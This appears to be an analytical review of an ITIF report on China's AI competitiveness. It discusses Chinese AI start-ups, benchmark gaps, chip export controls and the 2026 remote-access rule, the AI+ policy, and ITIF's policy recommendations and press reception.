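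The AI tigers have had mixed success. In Stanford HAI's chart of the organisations with the most notable models in 2025, Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) and Moonshot have three each and MiniMax has two. Baichuan and 01.AI, which Omaar also counts among the tigers, aren't on the chart, so each can have had at most one, although Baichuan had the best Chinese score on SuperCLUE in April 2024. Alibaba had 11, more than all the tigers on the chart combined, so Omaar's focus on start-ups missed the most productive Chinese developer.

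Omaar's two case studies were good choices in hindsight. Zhipu has kept releasing strong models even though the US Commerce Department has put the company on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

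Moonshot has come closest to the American leaders in general ability. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. By early December, after newer closed models had come out, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best of them on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on who released a model last, which is another reason to distrust two readings from 2024.

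A measure in days is less sensitive to this. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The 93 days is how long Moonshot took to match an earlier score, and it could take more or less time to match the newest models.

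Kimi does worse in a ranking based on real use. Agent Arena uses signs such as users' complaints and failed commands to estimate how well models carry out long tasks. After more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

None of these scores shows whether Chinese developers reached the frontier through their own inventions or by imitating others. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on this. The two committee chairmen are Republicans arguing for tighter rules on Chinese models, and even if the charge is true, it doesn't establish how much of the progress came from copying.

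There is also evidence of original engineering. 问舟 reports that Moonshot replaced some of K3.1 Pro's attention layers, which relate each piece of text to the others, with a design that needs less computation for long documents. *Kimi K3*, an Interconnects newsletter article on the model's predecessor, attributes DeepSeek's success with R1 to moving to reasoning models faster than many American companies, and Moonshot's with K3 to scaling up known methods well. Both are considerable achievements, though not quite the "breakthrough" innovation that Omaar says Zhipu aims for.

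### American companies that use Chinese models

Omaar noted in 2024 that Chinese open-weight models were "gaining significant traction". By 2026, large American companies were relying on them. The House report examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. No American open-weight model offered the same combination of price and performance.

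Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months.

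Three companies are too few to show how common this is across the economy, and the committees found much of the use hard to track. One reason is that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. A Chinese company can therefore become important to American businesses without earning revenue from them.

Low prices reflect more than efficiency. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help them bear. Some developers have begun to issue licences that require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

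## Chip controls, policy advice and the report's reception

ITIF says China depends entirely on the United States and its allies for the advanced chips that AI developers need, but predicts that restricting those chips won't hold China back.

The evidence of dependence comes from a Foreign Affairs article, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), which counts 17 Chinese language models that used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three built with Chinese-made chips. Omaar cites these figures but leaves out the article's claim that Chinese language models were years, not months, behind foreign ones. The figures are also weak evidence about the controls. The article came out only eight months after the first controls, and one of the three models built with Chinese chips dates from 2021, so many of the other models probably ran on chips that companies had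 bought legally.

### Leaks, substitutes and lost time

Export controls can slow Chinese AI even if some chips get through and the controls push China to make its own. Omaar gives good evidence that chips get through and mixed evidence about Chinese substitutes, but very little evidence that the controls fail to slow Chinese AI.

Omaar cites China's existing stock of chips and tens of thousands of resellers in the Pearl River Delta as leaks in the chip controls. Some companies rented access to chips they couldn't buy. iFlytek, a voice-recognition company on a US blacklist, allegedly did this with Nvidia's A100 chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, gives more examples in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (November 2024). In one, an Australian company set up a cloud service with Nvidia's newer H100 chips, partly to serve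 customers in China.

Some of this evidence also shows that the controls hurt buyers. Resellers said the price of certain Nvidia chips doubled within a week. Omaar mentions this as a sign of a busy market, but a company that pays twice as much per chip can buy only half as many on the same budget.

The main substitute in the report is Huawei's Ascend 910B chip, which Omaar calls competitive and cost-effective but less efficient than the A100. Huawei claimed the chip achieved up to 80 percent of the A100's performance in training language models, according to the USCC, but Nvidia was by then selling the newer H100. Omaar finds Huawei's "AI-in-a-box" products more promising. They combine the company's chips with industry software and pre-trained models, so a business can run AI on its own premises. These products are useful to a bank or a factory, but not to a start-up that needs thousands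 of chips to train a new model.

Omaar also admits that Chinese firms are weak in almost every part of chip design and manufacture. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was trying to make advanced processors with older equipment, and experts doubted that the process could ever compete commercially. According to the USCC, one reason is that a large share of the chips made with this equipment are faulty, which raises the cost of each working chip. China made only about 1 percent of its lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips.

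Huawei's phone operating system is the best precedent for Omaar's argument about substitutes. In 2019 the United States cut Huawei off from the licensed version of Android, and Western critics dismissed the company's replacement, HarmonyOS. The USCC reports that five years later HarmonyOS ran on more than 900 million devices. But Huawei could write an operating system with its own programmers, whereas making advanced chips requires machines that China can't yet build.

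There are also signs that other suppliers are replacing Nvidia in the Chinese chip market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of that market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by Law in Action. Huang has an interest in looser rules, and some of the fall follows directly from the ban on selling Nvidia's best chips, but by his figures other suppliers had still taken half the market.

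The controls are not the only reason for China's chip programme, however. China's state-led investment in semiconductors began in 2014, eight years before the controls, and totalled more than $150 billion by March 2024. The USCC nonetheless thinks the controls made the industry develop faster.

The best argument for the controls is that they can slow Chinese AI even if many chips get through, because developers need ever more computing power and the controls make chips scarcer and more expensive. OpenAI, Google and Meta were building systems with tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, and two analysts quoted by the USCC thought that buying so many was largely out of reach for Chinese companies. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found in 2024 that the controls affected hardware more than they affected talent, data or capital.

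ITIF itself conceded in its September 2024 summary of the series, quoted in Silicon UK's *China 'Closing Gap' With West In AI*, that export controls on equipment had "somewhat frustrated" Chinese progress in semiconductors. Controls on chipmaking machines may therefore work better than controls on finished chips, which are easier to smuggle or rent, but Omaar treats the two kinds of control together.

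The progress of Chinese models since 2024 doesn't show whether the chip controls work. By one measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the American leaders in December 2026, so the controls haven't stopped China from following closely. But China might have been closer still, or ahead, if its companies had been free to buy any chip they wanted. The USCC also notes that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does, so even effective controls that hurt Chinese start-ups might barely affect the army.

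### The 2026 rule on rented chips

The US government has since acted on the loophole Omaar described. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Export controls generally didn't apply because the chip never went to China.

The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with this by controlling what data centres do with their chips. It requires licences for advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,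 because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of its findings. That is roughly the electricity use of a million American homes. In the two weeks or so after the rule took effect, customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business.

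These figures support Omaar's point about leaks, but the scale of the cancelled business also suggests that the Chinese companies renting abroad had no equally good alternative at home. It is too early to know how losing access will affect them, because data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may train their models in China and run them in overseas data centres.

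The rule could still change. It is interim, and the government announced it as President Trump prepared for talks with Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Enforcement is also in dispute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on a Singapore investigation involving Nvidia and diverted chips.

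### AI+ and the missing adoption figures

In March 2024 the Chinese government announced an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into all sectors of the economy, a successor to "Internet+" in 2015 and "Smart+" in 2019. It had published few details by August, so Omaar describes proposals by delegates to that year's legislative and advisory sessions. The head of the software company 360 wanted large technology firms to work with research institutions, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. The finance chief of the social network Weibo asked for a market in training data, and the head of the phone maker Xiaomi suggested AI classes in schools. Many of the proposals came from company executives, so they partly reflect what businesses wanted from the state.

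If Chinese strategy puts industrial uses of AI first, as one expert interviewed for the report thought, rankings of language models leave out much of what China is trying to do. But the report gives no adoption rate for China and describes adoption by American firms as "low" without a number, so readers can't tell from it which country uses AI more.

This gap is serious because a country can be good at inventing a technology and bad at spreading it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the Foreign Affairs article, made that case to the Senate intelligence committee. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he argued that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" in its capacity to spread technology. An essay in China Leadership Monitor describes two well-known American assessments that credited China with great strength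 in AI based on research, start-ups and highly cited papers. Omaar relies on much the same indicators.

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed guidelines for AI+, covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They set a target of more than 70 percent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Meeting these targets wouldn't show whether factories had become more productive, since a phone with a built-in assistant could count towards them. The 2026 House report on Airbnb and DoorDash found heavy use of Chinese models at American companies, so it doesn't show how widely Chinese industry uses AI.

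### The eight recommendations

ITIF makes eight recommendations to Congress and the White House, four on developing AI and four on adopting it.

The first recommendation is to encourage private research by doubling the tax credit for research and development and restoring first-year expensing. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs over five years, starting halfway through the first, so a company that spent $10 million could deduct only $1 million that year. First-year expensing would let it deduct the full $10 million, which at the 21 percent corporate tax rate would save it $2.1 million that year instead of $210,000. The total deduction is the same, but the company gets it sooner. A larger tax credit, by contrast, would permanently reduce the cost of research.

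The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 restored first-year expensing for research done in the United States but didn't double the research tax credit. Both measures apply to research in general, so drug companies and carmakers benefit as well as AI developers.

Omaar also wants the government to fund AI research more flexibly. Some grants would release money as a project reached agreed milestones, and other funds would have no fixed programme, so that officials could quickly direct them to promising work. She proposes a national data strategy to give companies more access to training data, and cites China's National Data Administration, created in 2023, as an example. The proposal fits the report's evidence fairly well, since its best-supported finding on data is that access to government data helped Chinese facial recognition firms.

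The remaining recommendation on development is to avoid policies that weaken American companies and help Chinese ones. Omaar's examples are "overly stringent" export controls and "unwarranted" antitrust actions. Few people would defend either as described, and Omaar doesn't specify which controls or lawsuits she means. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, a looser policy of the kind Omaar favoured, but the November 2026 rule tightened controls.

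To increase AI adoption, Omaar recommends a national roadmap covering sectors such as education, transport and health care, and investment in broadband, cybersecurity and other digital infrastructure. Omaar also wants federal agencies to use more AI, with an AI centre at the General Services Administration (which the report calls the "Government Services Administration") choosing where to start.

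The most specific proposal in this group is a tax credit covering at least 50 percent of what employers spend on AI training. Employers may spend too little on training because workers can take their new skills to a competitor, and a credit would offset some of that loss. The credit would also pay companies for training they would have provided anyway, and the report doesn't estimate its cost.

The Trump administration took up several of these themes in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for faster adoption in government and industry and for better scientific datasets. It also asked the Treasury to clarify that workers need not pay tax on many AI courses their employers fund, which is worth much less to an employer than a tax credit for half the cost. The plan called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, so it overlaps with some of ITIF's advice but not with the report's main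 argument about China.

### The industry-funding objection

Jessica Kuntz, a technology policy consultant, calls ITIF an "industry-funded, pro-business think tank" in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* (Kuntz, 2024), an article for Tech Policy Press. Kuntz is discussing the September summary, which urges the United States to adopt "national power capitalism", but the description also applies to Omaar's report. The objection is that some of the advice would benefit the large technology companies among ITIF's donors.

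The donors don't all want the same things. Anthropic, a donor in 2026, has publicly supported strict chip controls, while Omaar warns against overdoing them. The funding also doesn't make the advice wrong, since a policy can serve both a company and the country.

A better reason for caution is that ITIF was recommending these policies years before it studied Chinese AI for this series, and most of them would be equally good or bad if China were far behind. Five of the six endnotes in the recommendations chapter cite earlier publications by ITIF or its Center for Data Innovation. The tax credit proposal cites a 2017 paper, and the call for a national AI strategy cites one from 2018.

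The antitrust advice has the least support. Omaar claims that if the government weakened the large technology companies, neither start-ups nor public funding could fill the gap, but offers no evidence. The report's account of China suggests the opposite, because Omaar credits much of the country's progress to competing start-ups.

### Press coverage and later use

The South China Morning Post focused its coverage on export controls. Jiang's article, *US chokehold on China's AI progress 'unlikely to succeed'*, opened with Omaar's prediction that American efforts to hold China back would probably fail.

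The article also misreads the figures on talent. The fuller version, in South China Morning Post's *US Chokehold on China's AI Progress 'Unlikely to Succeed'*, says that mainland China "expanded its share" of the world's top AI researchers from 29 to 47 percent, but those percentages refer to where researchers studied, not where they work.

The same article cites ITIF for totals of more than 234,000 Chinese and 172,600 American AI papers between 2017 and 2022. These numbers aren't in the text of Omaar's report. They may come from the Georgetown University research that the article names and Omaar cites for other figures. Silicon UK repeated the totals and combined the AI report with the ten-industry summary as if they were one study, so its readers would think that Omaar's findings on patents and papers had led to the call for "national power capitalism".

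The summary also drew coverage from Fortune (2024), which reported that Chinese AI was "close to, if not greater than" the Western level, a higher rating than ITIF's own of "near" the lead. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, then presented the findings of the series in The National Interest, according to ITIF's *How to Win Techno-Economic Competition with China* (2024).

In June 2025 the conservative Patriot Post quoted an ITIF report on China's rapid progress in AI research and application, according to ITIF's *For America to Win the AI Race, Keep Government's Hands Off* (2025). The report was probably Omaar's, which uses almost the same words. If so, the Patriot Post used the report's facts but, judging by the commentary's title, rejected much of its advice, since Omaar wants the government to spend more, plan more and use more AI.

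Researchers and officials have also used the companion report on semiconductors, by ITIF's Stephen Ezell. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), an economic simulation of China and the United States, cites it. The USCC cites Ezell's report for the estimate that China was about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. The commission's notes on chips, computing power, models, data and talent cite several ITIF publications, but not Omaar's.

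The USCC published its chapter less than three months after Omaar's report and drew on some of the same sources, including MacroPolo's talent data and the Foreign Affairs article. It concluded that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited industry insiders who said Chinese companies were at least a year behind on models, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who said they were at least two years behind.

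It also cites analysts who thought that by June 2024 Zhipu's GLM-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot had reached the level of GPT-4 on some measures. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so China could have matched a leading American model and still have been about a year behind. Omaar and the commission therefore disagree more about what to do than about where China stood. Both knew that Chinese companies were renting restricted chips through the cloud. Omaar took this as a sign that the controls wouldn't work, while the commission saw a gap in the rules that the government needed to address.
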